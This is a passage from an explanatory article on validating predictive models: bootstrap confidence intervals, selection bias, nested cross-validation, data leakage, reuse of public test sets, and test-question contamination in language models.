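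Noma and colleagues proposed two replacement confidence intervals. The location-shifted interval takes the middle 95% of the refitted models' AUCs on their own bootstrap samples and moves both ends down by the estimated optimism. It requires no extra fits, but it leaves out the uncertainty in the correction. The two-stage interval includes that uncertainty by repeating the whole correction inside every bootstrap sample and taking the middle 95% of the corrected values. With 2,000 samples at each stage, this requires fitting the model four million times.

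Both had good coverage for the AUC in their simulations. However, Takano and colleagues show that these intervals reflect uncertainty about how well the modeling procedure performs, not how well the fitted model performs.

Their own method for fitted-model performance, the nested error bootstrap, imitates the error that the analyst is worried about. It treats the original data as the population, which makes the true performance of each refitted model known:

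1. Refit the model to a bootstrap sample.
2. Calculate a corrected estimate for the refitted model by resampling from that bootstrap sample.
3. Subtract the refitted model's actual performance on the original data, which gives the error of the corrected estimate.
4. Repeat this many times, subtract each error from the original corrected estimate, and take the middle 95% of the results.

A shortcut avoids the inner resampling. Harrell's correction already produces an optimism value for each bootstrap sample and averages these values. The shortcut instead subtracts each value from the apparent performance and takes the middle 95% of the results.

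The choice makes little difference for the AUC in a sample as large as GUSTO-I. With 17 predictors, the two-stage interval was 0.783 to 0.856 and the nested one 0.776 to 0.848. If the logistic model is correct, the fitted coefficients are close to those that give the best possible AUC, and small errors in them barely lower the AUC. Models fitted to different samples therefore have nearly the same AUC, so the fitted model's performance is close to the procedure's.

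The calibration slope is different. These are the 95% intervals for the same model, whose corrected slope was 0.901:

| Method | Interval for the slope |
|---|---|
| Location-shifted | 0.901–0.901 |
| Two-stage | 0.877–0.924 |
| Nested error bootstrap | 0.755–1.053 |
| Shortcut | 0.763–1.053 |

The location-shifted interval has zero width because every refitted model has a slope of exactly 1 on its own bootstrap sample, and shifting these values all by the same amount keeps them equal.

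The two-stage interval is narrow for a better reason. The data determine the procedure's average slope quite precisely, because it depends mainly on the strength of the signal and the size of the sample. But the slope of a single fitted model varies a lot, because it depends on whether its sample happened to exaggerate the predictors' effects. Someone who applied the two-stage interval to the GUSTO-I model would be sure that its predictions were too extreme, but the nested interval includes 1, so the model could be well calibrated.

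In simulations by Takano and colleagues, the two-stage interval became less reliable for the fitted model's calibration as the data grew. With 40 events per variable, it contained the true value in only about 15 to 20% of samples, because it had narrowed much faster than the real variation between fitted models shrank. The nested intervals for the calibration slope and intercept contained the true value in 93.3 to 95.5% of samples, and the shortcut's intervals did so in 89.9 to 95.3%. With few events per variable, the shortcut's intervals for the AUC and the calibration slope were often too narrow.

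The theory behind these intervals covers unpenalised logistic regression with a fixed number of predictors. With many predictors, the correction can be so biased that the intervals miss the true value. When Park and Lee simulated 600 patients with 60 weak predictors, none of the 100 location-shifted intervals for the AUC contained the true value. For the Brier score, 8% did, but none did with 1,200 patients and 120 predictors, because the intervals shrank while the bias stayed the same. Takano and colleagues' intervals also start from Harrell's corrected estimate, so a large bias in it would presumably shift them too.

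## How can a validation estimate itself become too optimistic?

A validation estimate becomes too optimistic when the validation data influence the model they are meant to test. Most often, an analyst scores many models on the same cases, keeps the best one and reports its score. The estimate can also be too optimistic because test cases have copies in the training data or because an input reveals the outcome. Some of these mistakes can make a worthless model look nearly perfect, while others usually have almost no effect.

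### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 0.80, and an analyst measures each one on 400 cases. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.02, so some scores land above 0.80 and others below. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring model will score about 0.837, which is 0.037 above its true accuracy.

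The table shows the average excess in the winner's score when all the models have a true accuracy of 0.80 and their measurement errors are independent:

| Models compared | 100 test cases | 400 test cases | 10,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.075 | 0.037 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.130 | 0.065 | 0.013 |

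The excess is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test cases. It grows slowly with the number of models, less than doubling when the number rises from 20 to 1,000.

Scores on the same test set are usually correlated, because most models find the same cases hard. Each score's error then has a part that all the models share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every score up or down together, so it has no effect on which model wins, and it averages zero. Only the separate parts produce a bias:

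bias = σ√(1 − ρ) × a_K.

Here σ is the standard error of one score, ρ is the correlation between scores, and a_K is the average maximum of K independent standard normal draws (1.87 for K = 20). *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (Karim, 2026) uses this formula for medical risk scores. The scores of the two models tested earlier on the same 1,000 cases had a correlation of about 0.77. At that correlation, the bias for 20 models and a standard error of 0.02 would be 0.018, compared with 0.037 for uncorrelated scores.

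The bias is also smaller when the models differ in true accuracy, because the choice between them then depends less on chance. If two models' scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the higher score is on average 0.011 too high when the models are equally good, but only 0.002 too high when one is better by 0.05.

More validation data reduce the bias from picking the best-scoring model, but the usual confidence interval remains too optimistic because the standard error shrinks at the same rate. If 20 models are equally accurate and have independent errors, a nominal 95% interval for the best one contains the true accuracy only if none of the 20 scores is more than 1.96 standard errors too high. The probability of that is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%, at any sample size.

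Picking the model with the best score is still sensible, but it is a mistake to report that score as an estimate of how the model will do on new cases.

### Choosing genes before cross-validating

Around 2000, several groups reported that they could classify tumours almost perfectly from the activity of two or three genes. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) showed in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* that much of this success arose because the groups had used all their tissue samples to choose the genes before cross-validating a classifier built on those genes.

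One of the data sets had 62 colon samples, 40 from tumours and 22 from normal tissue, with measurements of 2,000 genes. If all those genes were independent noise, the one most correlated with tissue type would still have a correlation of about 0.45 in these data. Holding out a sample after choosing that gene doesn't correct for the chance correlation, because the sample's label was already used to choose the gene.

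Ambroise and McLachlan built a standard linear classifier by adding one gene at a time. When they chose the genes once from all the samples, leave-one-out cross-validation gave an error rate of 6.5% with three genes. When they chose the genes again within each training set of a ten-fold cross-validation, the error rate was about 15%. For a set of 72 leukaemia samples with 7,129 genes, the corresponding rates were 0% and about 5%. So the genes did carry real information, but the published error rates were much too low.

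They also shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times, which destroyed any real relationship between genes and labels. When they chose genes using all the samples, the cross-validated error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with only eight. When they chose genes within each training part, the error was between 40% and 45%. That is about right for useless predictions on these samples, since guessing "tumour" at random for 40 of every 62 samples would be wrong 46% of the time.

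### Tuning on pure noise

Choosing a setting such as the strength of a penalty is a milder form of the same error, because the analyst picks among tens of candidates rather than thousands of genes. Varma and Simon (2006) measured its effect in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*. They simulated at least 1,000 data sets, each with 40 cases (20 in each class) and 6,000 inputs that were all noise, so no classifier could do better than chance.

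They tuned two classifiers, shrunken centroids and a support vector machine. Shrunken centroids assigns a case to the class with the nearest average and has one setting, which controls how many inputs it uses. A support vector machine separates two classes by the widest possible margin, and they tuned two of its settings. For both classifiers, they chose the inputs using only each training part, so tuning was the only step they did outside the cross-validation. They then tested every tuned classifier on 20,000 new cases.

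| Classifier | Best cross-validated error | True error | Data sets with a cross-validated error below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 37.8% | 50.0% | 18.5% |
| Support vector machine | 41.7% | 50.0% | 22.2% |

A researcher with one such data set would have had about a one in five chance of reporting an error rate below 30% for a classifier no better than a coin flip.

Varma and Simon give a simple reason to expect the lowest of several error estimates to be too low. Suppose K settings are equally good and their error estimates are independent, each as likely to be too low as too high. The chance that at least one estimate is below the true error is then 1 − (1/2)ᴷ. With 20 settings, the chance that none is too low is less than one in a million. In practice, neighbouring settings give highly correlated scores, so the effective number of independent estimates is smaller.

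### Overfitting the selection criterion

Besides distorting the reported score, the choice can make the model itself worse, as Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. Their main classifier was kernel ridge regression, a flexible relative of ridge regression that predicts from the similarity between cases. They simulated 1,000 samples of 64 cases each and used a search routine to adjust the classifier's settings step by step to lower the four-fold cross-validation error. That error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as it does when a model overfits its training data.

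They then compared two versions of the classifier on 13 real and artificial benchmarks. The simple version has one setting for how quickly similarity fades with distance, while the flexible version has a separate one for every input. Making all these settings equal turns the flexible version into the simple one, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. When they chose the settings by leave-one-out error, the flexible version was significantly better on only one benchmark and significantly worse on most. On a heart disease benchmark with 170 training cases and 13 inputs, the flexible version had a lower leave-one-out squared error (37.0 against 42.6, summed over cases). But it misclassified 22.8% of new cases, compared with 16.7% for the simple version.

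A good score for choosing settings therefore needs low variance at least as much as low bias. A score that overstates every setting's error by the same amount still ranks the settings correctly, but an unbiased score that varies widely from sample to sample often doesn't. Cawley and Talbot suggest the remedies that work against ordinary overfitting, such as tuning fewer settings, penalising extreme ones, stopping the search early or averaging over several settings.

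Cawley and Talbot also measured the bias from the common habit of tuning the settings once on all the data in a "preliminary study" and then cross-validating with those settings fixed. On all 13 benchmarks, this gave a lower error rate than fresh tuning inside every training part, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, with only two settings to tune. The largest difference was on a breast cancer benchmark, where the error rate was 26.3% instead of 27.5%. That difference is much larger than the 0.2 points separating three different classifiers that they compared fairly on the same benchmark.

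Another popular shortcut was to tune on the first five of 100 training sets and use the median settings for all of them. This made kernel ridge regression look significantly better than two rival methods that had performed about as well in a fair comparison. Some test cases had been used in the tuning, but a simulation without this overlap still showed a bias. The median of five tuning runs is more stable than the single run available to a real user, so the shortcut made performance look better than a user would get, especially for unstable tuning methods.

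The correct procedure has two opposite names in the literature. Ambroise and McLachlan call it "external" cross-validation because the cross-validation is outside the gene selection, while Cawley and Talbot call it "internal" because the selection takes place inside the cross-validation.

### Nested cross-validation

The remedy is to treat every choice that uses the outcomes as part of the fitting procedure, and to cross-validate the whole procedure. With a set of candidate settings, nested cross-validation works as follows:

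1. Divide the cases into outer folds and set one aside.
2. Cross-validate every candidate setting on the remaining cases, and choose the setting with the best score. This is the inner loop.
3. Fit a model with that setting to all the remaining cases.
4. Score this model on the fold set aside in step 1.
5. Do the same for every other outer fold and average the scores.
6. Run the tuning once more on the full data, and fit the final model with the setting it selects.

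If the analyst also chooses inputs, that choice belongs inside steps 2 and 3. The analyst uses the best scores from the inner loop only to pick a setting and does not report them.

Varma and Simon tested the nested estimate on their simulated data. For the support vector machine, on data with ten informative inputs, the estimated error averaged 35.3% and the true error was 32.0%. For shrunken centroids on pure noise, the estimate averaged 54.2% and the true error was 50.0%. They attribute both differences to the outer loop, which trained on 39 cases instead of 40. That can't explain the result on noise, where every classifier has a true error of 50% however many cases it is trained on. A more likely cause is that leaving out one case from two classes of 20 leaves its class with 19 training cases against the other's 20, which tilts the predictions towards the wrong class.

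The nested cross-validation score estimates the performance of the whole procedure, including the tuning. It doesn't measure the performance of any one choice of settings, because the outer folds may well select different ones. The score also becomes too optimistic if the analyst uses it to make further choices. For example, someone who runs nested cross-validation for ten methods and reports the best result is again picking the highest of several noisy scores.

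The main drawback of nested cross-validation is the computation it requires. With ten outer folds, five inner folds and 20 settings, each outer fold takes 5 × 20 fits for tuning and one more for scoring, for a total of 1,010 fits. Tuning and fitting the final model takes another 101. For ridge regression and its kernel version, as for least squares, the leave-one-out score can be computed from a single fit. An inner loop that uses leave-one-out therefore needs only one fit per setting, which reduces the total for the ten outer folds to 200.

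Bates and colleagues' interval method, which shares the name, takes thousands of fits. Cao and Stringer (2026), in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, show how to get the same interval from one fit when the loss is squared error and the fitted values are Hy, as in ridge regression and spline smoothing. Their starting point is a version of the leave-one-out shortcut for a whole fold k:

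held-out residuals = (I − H_kk)⁻¹ × ordinary residuals,

where H_kk is the block of H that belongs to the cases in the fold. Applying this to every pair of folds gives all the errors that the method needs. The result is an interval for one penalty at a time. An analyst can now afford to compute it for many penalties, but the interval around the lowest point of the curve doesn't allow for having searched for that point.

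### Repeating the selection in every bootstrap sample

Analysts using Harrell's bootstrap correction often refit only the model they selected in each bootstrap sample, instead of repeating the whole selection. Karim studied how this affects comorbidity indices, which predict survival from a patient's other illnesses. Researchers typically build several indices, keep the best, and claim it predicts better than a fixed, published index such as the Charlson score.

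Karim simulated samples of 150 patients with 20 possible illnesses. Each candidate index used a different set of eight, and in the worst case all candidates were about equally good. The outcome of interest was how much the chosen index improved on the fixed one in concordance, a version of the AUC for survival times. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true improvement:

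| Candidate indices | Correcting only the winner | Repeating the selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% |
| 5 | 89% | 94% |
| 20 | 78% | 92% |
| 100 | 70% | 91% |

With 100 candidates and no true improvement, the usual method falsely declared the new index better about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. A larger sample didn't help. With 20 candidates, the usual interval contained the true value 78% of the time for 100 patients and 79% for 300, and its coverage was still too low with 2,000. As in the best-of-20 example, the bias and the standard error shrink together as the sample grows.

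The selection-aware bootstrap picks the best candidate again in every bootstrap sample and leaves the published index unchanged. It took no extra computing time in Karim's comparison, because the usual correction and the new one can share a resampling loop. Its intervals had about the same coverage as a cross-validation interval that also repeated the selection. The method has not been fully proven for exactly tied candidates, and it assesses only how well an index ranks patients, not whether the predicted risks are right.

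Nested cross-validation and the selection-aware bootstrap both depend on a record of every option the analyst considered. If a team has looked at plots, dropped a few variables and tried again, no program can repeat those decisions. In that case, a test set nobody has looked at gives a more reliable estimate.

### Kinds of leakage

Leakage is any route by which information from the validation data reaches the fitting or choice of the model. People also use the word for inputs that contain the outcome, although these do their damage at the moment of prediction. The main kinds differ in how much they tell the model about the test outcomes:

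- Preprocessing on all the data. The analyst computes averages for scaling, fills in missing values or finds principal components before splitting. If these steps use only the inputs, the model learns nothing about the test outcomes directly.
- Selection on the test data. The analyst uses test outcomes to choose inputs, settings, models or the moment to stop training.
- Duplicated cases. The same case, or a near copy, is in both the training and the test data. A nearest-neighbour classifier gets every such test case right by looking up the answer. With coin-flip labels and copies of 10% of the test cases in the training data, its accuracy would be 55% instead of 50%.
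- Features that encode the outcome. A model that predicts pneumonia might use a record of antibiotics that doctors prescribed after the diagnosis. This feature won't exist yet when a doctor needs the prediction.

The last kind is the hardest to find by validation. The antibiotic record is in the test data too, so a random split, nested cross-validation and the bootstrap would all make the model look excellent. To find the problem, someone has to check when and how each input was recorded.

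Leakage is common in published research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. As of May 2024, the running version of their survey, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, listed 648 affected papers in 30 fields, drawing on 41 papers that reported the errors. Some of the affected papers drew wildly overoptimistic conclusions.

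These numbers include only papers that somebody checked, so they don't give the share of research that is affected. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a commentary by the survey team in AI Snake Oil, calls the total of about 650 probably a vast underestimate. In many fields, researchers who look for leakage systematically find it in most of the studies they sample. Most of the fields on the list are medical, but the survey team suspects this is because medical researchers check each other's work more often.

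### How much does each kind of leakage matter?

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how much leakage changes results by deliberately adding leaks to 2,047 tabular data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. The median data set had 1,901 rows and 18 inputs. For each data set, Roth ran five-fold cross-validation once correctly and once with one mistake, then compared the AUCs. Most experiments used logistic regression or random forests.

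| Mistake | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling, removing outliers or finding principal components on all the data | 0.000 to +0.001 |
| Scaling, encoding and principal components together on all the data | −0.007 |
| Stopping the training at the best test score | +0.008 |
| Replacing each category with its average outcome, test cases included | +0.021 |
| Keeping the best of ten configurations by test score | +0.040 |
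| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | +0.045 |

Roth sums up the effect of preprocessing leaks on AUC as 0.005 or less. The one larger change came from combining three steps, and it lowered the AUC slightly. Even with only 50 rows, scaling on all the data added just 0.005. This mistake seems nearly harmless on ordinary tabular data, though machine learning courses emphasize it heavily.

Preprocessing matters much more when it uses the outcomes. Replacing a category such as a postcode with the average outcome of its cases added 0.021, because it passes test outcomes to the model. Choosing inputs on all the data added only 0.001 in 72 data sets with fewer inputs than rows. In 49 data sets with more than one input for every ten rows, it added 0.018 on average and up to 0.10. This fits the gene studies, which had far more inputs than cases.

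Some of the 0.040 gain from choosing a configuration is real, because the chosen model is better than a random one. Roth drew ten configurations at random from a pool of 19 forests, trees and logistic regressions, kept the one with the best test score, and compared it with a single configuration picked at random. With 100,000 rows the gain was still 0.035, and almost none of that can be noise. For data sets of about the median size, however, Roth estimates that 90% of the gain is noise.

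That estimate assumes that the gain from choosing a seed is pure noise, and that noise adds the same amount to the gain from choosing a configuration. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so all seeds should give equally good models. However, the size of the seed gain is uncertain. The main experiment found a gain of 0.045 for the best of ten seeds, but a follow-up found 0.016 for random forests and exactly zero for logistic regression, which involves no random choices. If 0.016 is the better measure of noise, noise explains only about two fifths of the gain from choosing a configuration.

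The results also include an unexplained offset. With only one configuration in the pool, there was nothing to select, so the average difference should have been zero. It was −0.021, which Roth attributes to noise. But an average over about 2,000 data sets that lies roughly 25 standard errors from zero must have another cause. The two workflows probably differed in some way besides the selection, so 0.040 is best treated as a rough estimate.

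Duplicates inflated performance estimates most for models that can memorise single cases. Roth reports the average rise in AUC divided by its standard deviation across data sets. With copies of 10% of the test rows in the training data, this ratio was 0.37 for naive Bayes (a simple classifier that treats the inputs as independent), 0.44 for logistic regression, 0.90 for random forests and 1.11 for decision trees without a size limit. For these decision trees, it rose to 1.38 when 30% of the test rows were copied. Analysts can create such copies by accident if they duplicate cases of a rare class to balance the data before splitting it. SMOTE, a popular method that creates artificial cases between real ones instead of exact copies, did not prevent the problem.

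Roth also checked the usual confidence intervals for cross-validation without any leak. The half-width of these intervals is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the scores from the five folds, divided by √5. Nominal 95% intervals contained the AUC from a withheld half of the data only 55% of the time. Using the multiplier for a sample of five raised coverage to 70%, and leaving out the division by √5 raised it to 87%.

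Both the shared training data described earlier and the design of the check contribute to the shortfall. The intervals were checked against the AUC from the withheld half, which is itself an estimate and about as noisy as the one from cross-validation. Even if the five folds were fully independent, such intervals would contain an equally noisy reference only about 76% of the time. The intervals therefore probably cover the fitted model's true AUC more than 55% of the time, though still well below 95%.

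These results come from clean, public tabular data sets with mostly independent rows. Roth didn't test images, text, neural networks, outcomes with more than two classes, or features that encode the outcome. Roth also added each leak artificially, so accidental leaks in a long, messy analysis could have different effects. Random splits hide problems in data with repeated patients or changes over time. In 14 data sets with real timestamps, random splits gave an AUC 0.023 higher on average than splits that kept the time order. Roth therefore advises checking the effect of preprocessing leaks in medical or time-ordered data before worrying less about them.

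## Does a public test set become less reliable with use?

A public test set can become less reliable with use, but repeated scoring has done surprisingly little harm to the large test sets that researchers have checked. Contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data, is a more serious problem for language models. A larger test set protects against the effects of repeated scoring but not against contamination.

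### How published scores influence later models

The mistakes in the last section happened within single projects, but a public test set can spread them across a whole field. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes how this happens in machine learning competitions, where teams submit models and see their scores on a leaderboard. A team may keep a change if its score improves and try something else if it drops. The team's model then depends on the test cases, even if nobody on the team has seen them. Choosing each analysis based on earlier results from the same data is called adaptive data analysis.

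If someone fixes k models before scoring any of them on m test cases, Hoeffding's 95% margin of error, widened to cover all k scores at once, is √(ln(40k)/(2m)), which grows very slowly with k.

If the analyst chooses each model after seeing the earlier scores, the margin must cover every model that any series of scores could have led to. Each score can take m + 1 values, so there are (m + 1)ᵏ⁻¹ possible series before the last model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use this kind of counting argument. Here it gives a margin of

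√([(k − 1) ln(m + 1) + ln(40k)]/2m).

A simple example shows that reusing a test set can inflate measured accuracy, which a weak guarantee alone doesn't prove. Suppose the labels of m test cases are coin flips, and someone submits k models that guess at random, reverses the guesses of every model that scored below 50%, and takes a majority vote of all k. Each model now has a slight advantage on the test cases by luck, and voting combines these advantages. The vote's expected test accuracy is about Φ(√(2k/(πm))), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, but its true accuracy is still 50%.

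With 10,000 test cases, the figures are:

| Models scored | Margin, models fixed in advance | Margin, models chosen adaptively | Excess accuracy from the voting trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.067 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.214 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.679 | 0.100 |

After 1,000 models, the guaranteed margin for adaptively chosen models is too wide to be useful, and the trick produces an error more than four times the margin for fixed models. A better proof might shrink the adaptive margin, but not below the error from this trick, as long as the test set returns exact scores.

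### The reusable hold-out

Dwork and colleagues' solution is to return less information. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, lets the analyst use the training data freely but controls all access to the hold-out set. It needs a threshold, a noise level and a budget, and works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the threshold.
2. When the analyst submits a model, compute its average score on the training set and on the hold-out set.
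3. If the two scores differ by less than the noisy threshold, return the training score. The analyst learns only that this score is about right.
4. If they differ by more, return the hold-out score with some noise added, reduce the budget by one, and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Step 3 also adds fresh noise to the comparison each time. The noise hides the influence of any single hold-out case, a property called differential privacy, which comes from research on protecting personal data. An analyst who can't detect individual cases can't fit models to their random variation. The hold-out size that the theorem requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. The number of models that overfit the training set has a larger effect, but the limit on that number can still grow almost as fast as the square of the hold-out size.

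However, the constants in the proof are very large. Suppose an analyst wants to test 1,000 models, expects up to ten to overfit, and wants every answer to be within 0.1 of the truth with 95% probability. The theorem then requires about 17 million hold-out cases. In their experiments, Dwork and colleagues used settings too low for the proof to apply.

A test of the algorithm used pure noise, with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 hold-out cases, 10,000 variables and coin-flip labels. The simulated analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label was at least one standard deviation from zero, with the same sign, in both sets. A classifier then combined the votes of up to 500 of these variables. With an ordinary hold-out set, its accuracy was over 63% on both the training and hold-out data, but 50% on fresh data.

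Chance alone explains the 63%. About 500 of the 10,000 useless variables will pass the filter, with an average hold-out correlation of about 0.015, and a vote among them is right about 63% of the time on the hold-out set. When the analyst used Thresholdout instead, the reported accuracy was off by at most about 0.04. In a second experiment, 20 variables carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

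Cross-validation or the bootstrap wouldn't have helped if the analyst had used the same data to choose the variables and to test the final classifier, as in the gene studies. Nested cross-validation works only when a program can repeat the selection, whereas Thresholdout also works when analysts change their plans after each result. For leaderboards, Hardt recommends a related algorithm called the Ladder, which updates a team's score only when a new submission clearly beats the team's previous best.

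### What happened in 120 competitions

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, provides a natural test of the theory. It usually splits each test set at random into a public part, which determines the leaderboard during the competition, and a private part, which determines the winner. If competitors overfit the public part, their public scores should be better than their private ones.

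In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They found little overfitting, with possible effects typically below one percentage point of accuracy. The most popular competition scored by accuracy had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test cases. With that many submissions and coin-flip labels, the voting trick could add about 12 points. The actual public and private scores matched closely, even among the top tenth of submissions.

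Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had larger gaps. One split its data into two systematically different parts. Another had about 4,000 test cases, but they came from only seven people. The other three had a public or private part with only 90 to 209 cases. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum, though they say a reliable recommendation would need a broader study.

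They did find signs of mild overfitting. In the four largest accuracy competitions, gaps too big to be chance were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submission, as one would expect from reuse. In one, a contest to predict insurance purchases, the top submissions had public scores about one point too high. But with nearly 200,000 test cases, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. The significance test also treated submissions as independent, although many teams probably used the same software. For the 86 competitions with other measures, such as AUC, they couldn't calculate the role of chance from Kaggle's data.

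### Why ImageNet scores fell on new images

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) got a more alarming result in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They rebuilt the test sets of two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), using new images from the original sources and following the original instructions as closely as they could. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

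Recht and colleagues did not attribute these drops to reuse, although people often cite them as evidence of damage from it. They split each drop into the effects of reuse, different images, and chance, with chance accounting for only about one point. If reuse had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after years of tuning on the same test set. But they generally lost the least, and the ranking barely changed.

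Their simple model of image difficulty helps to explain this pattern. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and accuracy is Φ of a scaled difference between the skill and the average difficulty. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls equally for every classifier, which costs the best ones fewer percentage points. The last column applies this calculation to some of the published accuracies:

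| Benchmark and classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Fall in Φ⁻¹(accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, best | 98.4% | 95.5% | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, VGG | 74.2% | 61.9% | 0.35 |
| ImageNet, best | 82.9% | 72.2% | 0.36 |

On CIFAR-10, a single change in difficulty explains all three drops almost perfectly. On ImageNet, accuracy drops slightly more for the newer classifiers. If the best classifier had dropped only as much as AlexNet, it would have scored 73.7% instead of 72.2%. Reuse might explain this 1.5-point difference, but so might chance or a wider range of difficulty in the new images. Recht and colleagues also admit they can't rule out that reuse lowered every model's new score equally, though it would be odd if a decade of further tuning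 had not increased the effect.

A second experiment showed how strongly the choice of images affects accuracy. Paid workers looked at candidate photographs and selected those that belonged to a given class. The share of workers who selected an image is its selection frequency, which averaged 0.71 for the original ImageNet test images. Recht and colleagues then built three new test sets from the same pool of candidates:

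| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most selected images in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contained correctly labelled images, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between them. Harder images are therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the drop. The matched set had a slightly higher selection frequency than the original, so it should have been no harder. Measurement noise may explain the discrepancy. Only about ten workers judged each image, so some poor candidates will have got a high frequency by luck, and the chosen images were probably harder than their frequencies suggest.

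### Why reuse did so little damage

The voting trick works because it uses every score, including the bad ones, and combines models that have nothing in common. Researchers rarely do this, and mostly build on methods that clearly improved the best score while ignoring small differences. Recht and colleagues therefore suggest that the field may unintentionally follow something like the Ladder algorithm.

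The number of models people could realistically submit is much smaller than the number that could exist. Most image classifiers learn from the same training data with similar methods, and researchers discard those that fit the training data badly. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows in theory and experiments that image classifiers make similar predictions, and that this similarity helps a test set stay reliable for longer. If two models agree on 85% of the cases, luck can affect the comparison between them only through the other 15%. Their accuracies can still differ by up to 15 points, which leaves room for real progress.

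Recht and colleagues found little evidence favoring either explanation. All of these findings come from classification, and mostly from people trying to build good models. A developer who only wanted a high score, or an automated search that used every test result, could make a test set even less reliable.

### When the test questions are in the training data

Developers train language models on huge collections of web text, which can include test questions with their answers. This contamination doesn't depend on how often anyone publishes a score. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help if the training data include those too.

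*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a direct check on four public base models, which are language models trained to continue text but not yet made into assistants. In November 2026, researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, none of which were in the prompt. One model reproduced a spelling mistake from the original test.

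The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote the full question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong:

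| Base model | Original average | Leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE fell from first to last. If a model exactly reproduces a long question that wasn't in the prompt, that is strong evidence that it saw the question in training. WinoGrande is an exception because it consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model that sees one can guess the other. All four models "leaked" 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, and these matches account for about a third of the small losses for DeepSeek and Hy3.

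The recalculated score, which marks leaked questions wrong, doesn't measure a model's true ability. It is too low if the model could have solved some of those questions without having seen them, and too high if the check missed other leaks. Finding no matches would not prove that the training data were clean. The result also depends heavily on the matching rule. HumanEval and HumanEval+ use the same programming questions but can have different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced nearly all the questions in both, but it also reproduced the listed solution for only 6% of HumanEval+ items. When a leak required reproducing both the question and the solution, marking the leaked items wrong cut ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100 to 4, but its HumanEval+ score only from 85 to 79. If reproducing the question alone counts as a leak, ERNIE's overall average falls to 60.9.

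We can calculate from the published figures that ERNIE scored about 86% on the GSM8K items it did not reproduce, compared with 91% on the full test. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored about 50% on the items it did not reproduce, compared with 59% on the full test and 48% to 51% for the other three models. So contamination may explain ERNIE's whole lead on GPQA, but its real ability is probably much closer to the original scores than a drop of 17 points suggests. This comparison is imperfect because the questions a model fails to reproduce may be harder or may have leaked in another form.

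Another approach is to change the questions. MaxxBench modifies the requirements or starting code of 89 coding tasks from an existing test and updates the checks to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the modified ones, while Moonshot's Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These results show that success on the familiar tasks doesn't fully carry over to similar ones, but they don't prove contamination. The developers may have trained on similar tasks without using the test itself, or the modified tasks may be harder, as the new ImageNet images probably were.

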